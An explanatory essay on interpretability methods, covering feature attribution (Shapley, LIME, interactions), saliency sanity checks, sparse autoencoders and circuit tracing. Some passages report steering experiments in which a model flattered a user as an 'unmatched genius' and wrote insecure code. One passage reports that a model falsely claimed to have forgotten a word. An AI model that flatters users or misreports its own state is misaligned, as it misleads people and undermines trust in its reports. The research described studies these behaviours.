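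B's scores are the same by symmetry. An employee who saw them would learn that the changed number and the large sum mattered equally, which is true of both assistants. But if she corrected the account number, the first assistant would pay and the second would still ask. The scores leave out how the inputs combine, which she needs to know to predict what the assistant will do next.

Any method must give each input 0.5 if its scores have to add up to 1 and it treats A and B alike, so the problem isn't specific to Shapley's formula. LIME's scores don't have to add up to 1, and it can give the two rules different scores because it gives more weight to copies close to the original. If each removed input cuts a copy's weight to a third, for example, the best-fitting sum gives both inputs 0.75 under "and" and 0.25 under "or". But a model that added 0.75 for each input would get the same scores as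 "and", so LIME's scores are still ambiguous.

Researchers can recover the missing information by scoring combinations of features as well. For two inputs, the interaction score is

v(A and B present) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

This equals 1 under "and", where both inputs are needed, and −1 under "or", where either input is enough. The employee could use these scores to tell the two assistants apart.

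Combinations are hard to search because there are so many of them. A 1,000-word text has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that makes the search practical for language models by looking for the few combinations that matter. On long inputs, masking the features that the method ranked highest changed the model's output more than masking those chosen by methods that score features one at a time. On questions that took at most three sentences to answer, the method was also better than other interaction methods at finding the combinations that people had marked as relevant.

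Faster methods have followed, but they still trade off accuracy against computation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) compares two of them, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP. ProxySPEX saves computation by discarding small terms from its approximation of the model. As it keeps more of them, its accuracy approaches ProxySHAP's, but it needs substantially more computation.

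### Snow and wolves

A ranking can be very informative when a model's output depends mostly on a single cue. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, choosing 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

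They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that counted most, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations, so some of the change may have come from further thought. Still, the shift is large, and it is the right one for anyone deciding whether to use the classifier.

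LIME also helped with a less artificial problem, a classifier that sorted messages from internet newsgroups into "atheism" and "Christianity". The classifier was 94% accurate on test messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. This word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about religion, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Workers recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, raised its accuracy on these pages by deleting words in LIME's lists that seemed irrelevant.

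In both cases people supplied a step missing from the scores. LIME highlighted some white patches, and the students inferred the rule "if there is snow, answer wolf". That was easy because the rule had one condition and everyone recognises snow. If the classifier had output "wolf" only for grey animals in snow, the highlighted patches would have covered both the fur and the snow, and the students could not have told from them whether the rule was "grey fur and snow" or "grey fur or snow".

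### Maps that ignore the model

Users of rankings also need to know whether the scores depend on the model at all. For images, many methods produce a saliency map, which marks the pixels that seem to matter most. One method calculates the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

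In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random.

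Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. After randomisation, its maps still showed the shape of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed that the network had lost everything it had learned.

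The second test used networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture, produces strikingly similar images without using a model. A map can therefore look convincing simply because it traces the object a person would look at.

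*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. When a photograph shows one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. So its original failure does not prove that the method is always insensitive to the model.

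Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier and found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use a feature's score to predict what would happen if that feature changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot in general be trusted to answer such questions better than random guessing.

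A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Let its output be

f(x) = 0.8x² − x

and let the actual input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. The output is −0.2 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Since the scores have to add up to the difference, the only feature gets a score of −0.2. A user might conclude that raising x lowers the output, but at x = 1 the slope is +0.6, so raising x slightly increases it. The score covers the whole distance from the baseline to the input, while the user's question is about what happens close to the input.

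The main theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. The theorem also has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include some that behave in a given way near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

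Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. For every model whose output rises with income, there is another with the same score for income whose output falls. Suppose that someone uses only the scores to test for a certain behaviour. Let sensitivity be the test's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity its worst-case chance of reporting correctly that it is absent. Then

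sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

A coin toss does equally well, since it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5.

This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed individual features and checked whether the scores predicted how the networks responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

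These problems arise even when SHAP calculates Shapley values correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores do show what changing a feature would do. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times with the feature changed. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is the method of intervention on a large scale, and someone who can run the model that many times has little need of a ranking to answer that question.

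### Why methods disagree

Two methods can also rank the same features differently for the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. It also compares six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on two tabular datasets, one dataset of news texts and one of images.

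On the news texts, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. The results for images depended on what counted as a feature. When the features were patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they were single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001. In a separate survey, 86% of responses indicated that people either settled such conflicts by rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

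More recent work has found similar conflicts. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. A bank that had to give an applicant the main reason for a refusal would get a different answer from each method.

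Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that such conflicts often arise because the methods calculate different quantities. Each method must define what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, or which altered inputs count as close. Suppose a model uses income and age, and older applicants tend to earn more. To treat income as absent, one can replace its value with the income of a random applicant or of a random applicant of the same age. The two choices give different Shapley values, and both calculations can be correct.

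This defence shows that the methods don't contradict one another, but it makes each score harder to use. "Income contributed 0.3" is incomplete unless the reader knows what income was compared with. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to publish these choices alongside the scores, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

The way data is prepared can similarly change the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed but sorted age, a continuous feature, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases. Yet between 45% and 94% of cases, depending on the experiment, had a large change in the SHAP score for age with no change in the predicted class. The paper shows that SHAP was in effect explaining the same model on a rounded input. The scores were therefore not mistaken, but they would mislead a reader who took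 them to measure the influence of age itself.

Retraining a model can also change how its features rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examined 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another may produce a model that relies mainly on the second. No ranking can then reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated features tied.

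Caraker and colleagues emphasise that SHAP calculates its values correctly for each model. If the models rely on different features, their rankings should differ. An employee who wants to know why this assistant queried this invoice is not helped by an average over 25 other assistants. The instability matters more to someone who treats the ranking as a finding about the world, for example that income makes borrowers repay.

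### Approximations and narrow questions

LIME explains a model by building a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin (2018) opposes this approach for decisions with serious consequences. She argues that explaining black boxes is likely to prolong bad practice and could do great harm, and that developers should instead build models people can understand.

Explaining a black box with a simpler model that imitates it can mislead in two ways. First, the imitation will give a different output in some cases, unless the black box itself computes something simple. If the two agree in 95 cases out of 100, the imitation is wrong about the other five, and an applicant who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Second, the imitation may give the same output for a different reason. A bank's model might refuse people because of their postcode, while the imitation reproduces most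 of its decisions using income, which varies with postcode. An applicant could then be told she was refused because of her income, which is plausible but false.

Gilpin and colleagues count measurable accuracy as an advantage of LIME, since one can run the simple model and compare its outputs with the original's. That comparison guards against the first danger but not the second, because the imitation that used income would score well. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using an approximation to derive explanatory statements about the original model. This seems the right way to use one, because the statement "the bank refused her because of her income" can then be tested on the bank's own model.

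Rudin's alternative is attractive when a decision rests on a few recorded facts, as many decisions about credit or bail do. It helps much less with the invoice assistant, because nobody has built a model that can handle arbitrary business correspondence and is also simple enough to read.

Some questions do not require a full account. Mittelstadt notes that an explanation of a single output need not include every step that led to it, and that one critically influential feature can be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis because of an error in how the data was assembled. If that number appears near the top of a ranking, engineers have good reason to remove it, even if they don't know how the model combined it with the patient's symptoms.

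Scores for inputs, even with every interaction included, also can't show how a model computes its output. Shapley values depend only on the output a model gives for each input, so two models that always give the same outputs for the same inputs get the same scores. One assistant might compare two account numbers digit by digit, while another subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is zero. If both ask and pay in exactly the same cases, we can tell them apart only with evidence from inside the models.

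## What does a list of internal features leave out?

Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features that were active when the assistant read the invoice. The list could show which concepts played a part in the assistant's question, but not how the model combined those concepts or what it did with them.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more that are nearly so.

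Take a network with two neurons and three concepts, whose directions point as far apart as possible:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the value −0.5 when either B or C is present, so its value alone can't distinguish them. Any concept that occurs by itself can be identified from both neurons together. But if all three occur at once, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same values as when none is present. The arrangement works only if few concepts occur at the same time. This is plausible for language, since any one passage mentions very few of the things people write about.

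In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random sample of the features they found with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had a language model describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict from each description when the feature or neuron would be active. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

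### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoders in this study worked on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each had two layers. The first, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature, and the second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the model's activity from those activations. If x is the model's activity at one token, fᵢ the activation of feature i and dᵢ its direction, then

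fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training finds the directions d and the other constants (e, c and b) by making this sum as small as possible on average:

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + fₙ|dₙ|)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The second is a penalty for every active feature, weighted by λ, which keeps most features at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token.

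This objective has no term for concepts or for how the model uses its own activity. Suppose the model represents "invoice" and "changed number" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points midway between them can rebuild the same activity with an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the two concepts occur together often enough and the autoencoder has an unused feature, training will favour the combined feature, even if later layers of the model treat the two concepts separately.

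### How features get their labels

The autoencoder produces features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do so. The best-known example from 2024 is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which came from the largest of the three autoencoders. To check its label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well the label fitted the text for roughly 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The label fitted strong activations very well, but weaker ones often came from text about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges.

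*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. According to the post, most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They had more difficulty establishing the reverse, whether a feature becomes active every time its concept comes up, and had no rigorous way to measure this.

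They also tested the label by changing the feature's activation, a method called steering. When they fixed the activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* also reports that with the feature turned up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

### From concepts to propositions to attitudes

Even a list with perfectly accurate labels would omit two things that Chalmers considers essential. The first is the proposition, which is something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

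The second case might also activate a feature for negation, but adding that feature to the list wouldn't show what the negation applies to. "Pay", "ask" and "not" fit both "ask, don't pay" and "pay, don't ask", and the employee needs to know which of these the assistant represented.

Second, a list of features leaves out the system's attitude, or stance, towards a proposition. Chalmers's example is "Australians are unsuccessful", which a system might believe, have as a goal, or suppose for the sake of argument. In the invoice case, the assistant's model might represent "the account number has changed" because it compared the two numbers, because the employee asked what it would do if the number changed, or because a fraudster told it to alter the supplier's record. The proposition is the same in each case, but the explanations are very different. The argument does not depend on language models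 having minds, since Chalmers also accepts looser counterparts of belief and desire, such as a thermostat's representations of the current and target temperatures.

A feature's label doesn't show how the model uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and discarded features that were also active when someone asked about the weather. One remaining feature had a label about artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against inferring that the model had malicious goals, because the same feature might help it explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

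Another feature became active when the model read code with security flaws. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation to five times its maximum, the model wrote code with such a flaw. The label "unsafe code" fits both cases, but recognising a flaw in someone else's program is very different from writing one.

### Concepts and habits

Chalmers also doubts that every feature stands for a concept. A person can flatter people constantly without thinking of it as flattery, or even without having the concept. A feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user may therefore reflect a way of behaving rather than something the model represents.

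It is hard to tell whether the feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "sycophantic praise" represents the concept of flattery or the model's own tendency to flatter. They found it in passages where characters flatter emperors and masters, which suggests that it represents something about the text. They then increased the feature's activity while a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally answered that the saying was old and well known, but with the feature raised, it called the user an unmatched genius. This result fits both interpretations, since activating either the concept or the tendency could produce flattery. A better test would compare the feature's activity when the model discusses flattery neutrally with its activity when the model flatters someone without mentioning flattery.

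The word "caution" in the list for the invoice is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the model represented the situation as calling for caution, or only that it was in a state that usually leads to cautious replies.

### Who owes whom

"Anna owes Ben" and "Ben owes Anna" contain the same concepts but describe opposite debts. If a model represented each sentence only by adding up the directions for its concepts, it could not distinguish them, because

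Anna + owes + Ben = Ben + owes + Anna

To answer questions about who owes whom, the model has to record which name is the debtor and which is the creditor. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that in simple cases models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity by using abstract tags called binding IDs. Suppose a text says that Alex sells beans and John sells pies. The internal activity at "Alex" encodes both Alex and a tag, and the activity at "beans" encodes beans and the same tag. John and the pies share a second tag. To say what Alex sells, the model retrieves the item whose tag matches his.

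They tested this by swapping the positions of the two items' activity. A model that relied on position would now output that Alex sells pies. The models still paired each person with the original item, as expected if the tags had moved with the items.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes more specifically what the tags contain. It identifies a small set of directions that mainly encode the order in which people and items appeared in the text, and reports that this information affects which item the model binds to which person. The two accounts seem compatible, because if the activity for "beans" encodes that beans came first, it will still do so after someone moves that activity.

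This evidence comes from texts that pair each person or box with one item. "Anna owes Ben" is harder, because a shared tag would show only that the two people belong together, and the model must also record who owes whom. Williams and colleagues still consider it an open question whether, and how, models build representations of whole propositions out of smaller ones.

An autoencoder could in principle find tags of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found features that were active at a particular position in a list, regardless of which item was there. A record of features at every token could then show that "Anna" and "first" were active together, but a single list for the whole sentence would lose that information.

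### What autoencoders miss and how they differ

The rebuilt activity is also only an approximation of the original. Researchers measure its accuracy by explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activity that the rebuilt version reproduces. In Templeton and colleagues' study it was at least 65%, so up to about a third of the variation could have been missing. The missing part could be mostly noise or could include something the model's answer depended on, and explained variance doesn't show which. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) cites such failures as a reason to use the model itself, instead of an approximation of it, to trace how it produces an answer.

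Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the less likely it was to have a feature. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity may still represent the missing boroughs, because several features can identify something together. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City, but someone who searched the list for the city's name would not find it.

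The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next size up, and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The larger autoencoders also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. So one list might contain "fraud", while another, from the same run of the same model, contains "forged invoices" and "stolen passwords".

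The features an autoencoder finds depend on the random numbers from which training starts, as well as on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those numbers. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs. An older design that uses the penalty described above produced more consistent features than a newer one that caps the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

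Williams and colleagues find such results less troubling because they doubt that a network has one true set of parts. On their view, eleven features for San Francisco may suit one purpose and a single feature another. This is a fair answer to variation in size, but it is less convincing for variation between random starts, because nobody chooses random numbers to suit a purpose. An explanation that names a feature from one run should at least show that changing the feature affects the model as expected from its label.

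### Labels that fit random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted a test that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for saliency maps. They took models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activity of both the original and the random models. A language model then labelled a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder and had to use the labels to identify the tokens that activated them.

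The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smaller models. When each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, as a control, the scores fell almost to chance.

Features in a random network can have accurate labels because the network still responds differently to different tokens. For example, a feature may be active whenever the word "invoice" appears, and "the word invoice" is then an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers became less specific to single tokens in trained models but not in random ones, a difference that the scores did not capture. A high score therefore shows that a label describes when the feature is active, not that the feature reflects anything the model has learned.

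In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activity built from known directions. There were 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The best type recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, that type recovered 99.9% and the others found almost none.

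Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). But the most successful version could adjust its directions by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. When the directions were fixed, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. So learning the directions helped, though less than one would hope. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

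The researchers also tested whether single features can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment. For each concept, they picked the feature that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it, and trained a simple classifier on that feature. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 and the normal ones 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

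Anyone who already knows which concept to look for can use a simpler method and train a classifier, called a probe, directly on the model's activity. A probe avoids the autoencoder's errors, and Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which autoencoders did worse than hoped in practical applications. Templeton and colleagues point out that a probe needs labelled examples for each concept, while one autoencoder provides millions of features at once. The autoencoder's main advantage is therefore that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

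### What features can show

Some features seem to come closer to propositions than Chalmers's argument might suggest. He grants this, and mentions a feature for code being unsafe. A related feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in code. Templeton and colleagues found that it was active for a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, for division by zero and for invalid inputs, but not for a spelling mistake in ordinary English. The model produced an error message when they raised the feature on correct code, and when they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

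This feature can naturally be read as "there is an error here", where "here" is the position in the text. In these experiments, changing the feature also made the model respond as though that proposition were true or false, which is some evidence about the model's attitude to it as well. But not every proposition can have its own feature. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a dedicated feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. A thousand names yield 999,000 different claims of the form "X owes Y". Most of these appear in no training text, so a model that understands one of those must build it from parts.

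Steering is good evidence for a label, particularly when researchers derive the label from texts where the feature is active and then test it where the feature is normally inactive. But a feature set to ten times its usual maximum may have effects it never has in ordinary use. To find out which features mattered to a particular answer, researchers can switch them off one at a time.

Templeton and colleagues measured the effects of individual features on a model's completion of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which the model completed with "Sacramento". The five features with the largest effects stood for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. By activation, however, the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.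 When the question was about the Lakers' biggest rival, switching off the California feature had little effect. Templeton and colleagues admit that they chose a somewhat favourable example, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate results. Even in this example, the list of effects does not show how one feature influenced another, which requires tracing the connections between them.

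Researchers can also use lists of features to decide what to test. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes autoencoders for image models mainly as a source of hypotheses that researchers can check by controlled experiments. In one example, a user told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word remains in its input. Among the features active just before the reply, Templeton and colleagues found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer, so the experiment does not show that an internal conflict caused the original false one.

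## How are the steps from input to output traced?

Researchers trace the connections between internal features by drawing an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature influenced the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku to find activity for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin".

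### A more readable copy of the model

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity at one point, but it does not describe how an MLP layer turns that activity into something else. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a related network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP layer there and of every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, and Dₖₗ converts them into contributions to layer l, then

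imitated output of MLP layer l = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Training brings a transcoder's outputs close to the real ones while keeping most of its features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with the transcoder and leave its attention layers unchanged, producing what they call a replacement model. They tested one for a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half of the time. This makes it a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, so they correct it separately for each prompt.

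Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP layer's output and its imitation. They add these differences back as fixed quantities, called error nodes. They also fix some scaling factors and each head's attention pattern, which is the share of information the head copies from each position. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

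The correction guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence of a good explanation. A transcoder that had learned nothing would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further.

### How strong is an arrow?

Once attention and scaling are fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a constant. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

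arrow from s to t = aₛ × w(s→t)

The constant w covers every direct route from feature s to feature t, including routes through attention from one position to another. It excludes routes that pass through a third feature. The arrows into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total exceeds a threshold.

A feature can also matter through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the arrows' signs, rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, multiply the arrows along each path, and add up the paths. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, the total influence of every node on every other is

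B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A counts routes of one step, A² routes of two steps, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the features for saying "Austin" get 0.5 of their input from "Texas" and 0.125 directly from "Dallas", and that "Texas" gets 0.8 of its input from "Dallas". Then the influence of "Dallas" is 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.525. Its direct arrow accounts for less than a quarter of that.

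Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph against the original model by switching off one feature at a time and measuring how much other features changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, so they are a fairly good but far from exact guide to which features affect which others.

The same calculation yields two measures of how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the input without meeting an error node. The completeness score, which uses "complete" in another technical sense, also counts partly explained nodes. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, weighted by how much the node matters to the answer. In one example, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. The replacement score is lower because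 gaps accumulate across steps. If each step explains 80% of its input, two steps together explain only 64%. A newer transcoder design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness on 100 prompts, so about 38% of the influence still came from error nodes.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the answer. For one prompt about an acronym, stricter pruning had the following effect:

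| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

No particular graph size is a natural stopping point. A person can understand 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the smaller graph leaves out much of what produced the answer.

The researchers then group features that play a similar part on this prompt. In another acronym example, the model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. No automatic method they tried produced all the groups they needed.

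Grouping features by hand leaves room for judgement. The group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "Texas" includes a feature for law and government in Texas, although the question about Dallas has nothing to do with law. The label summarises what these features contribute to one answer, and the same feature might belong in a different group for a prompt about Texan courts.

### From Dallas to Austin

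Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku assigned a probability of 98% to "Austin". After pruning and grouping, the graph had four main parts:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activated the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activated features that promote the name of some capital, which Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital".
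- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together made "Austin" more likely, both directly and through a group labelled "say Austin".
- A shortcut led straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, while also using a direct association between Dallas and Austin. An explanation that included only one of these routes would be incomplete. The feature list "Dallas, state, capital, Texas, Austin" shows neither route, and it would be the same if the word "capital" had helped to activate "Texas".

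The arrows imply that it did not. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in the original model by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of the wrong states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself made the model continue with words that were not names of capitals.

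They also replaced the "Texas" features with features from similar prompts about other places, such as Oakland for California:

| Put in place of "Texas" | Multiple of normal activation | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

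The prompt still contained "Dallas" every time. These answers strongly suggest that the later steps take whatever place the earlier ones supply and look up its capital. The later steps work less readily for places that are not American states, which needed a much stronger intervention.

The swaps do not measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues inverted the "Texas" features, which may have pushed the model away from "Austin" more than removing them would have. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the effects have to match the graph's direct arrows. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

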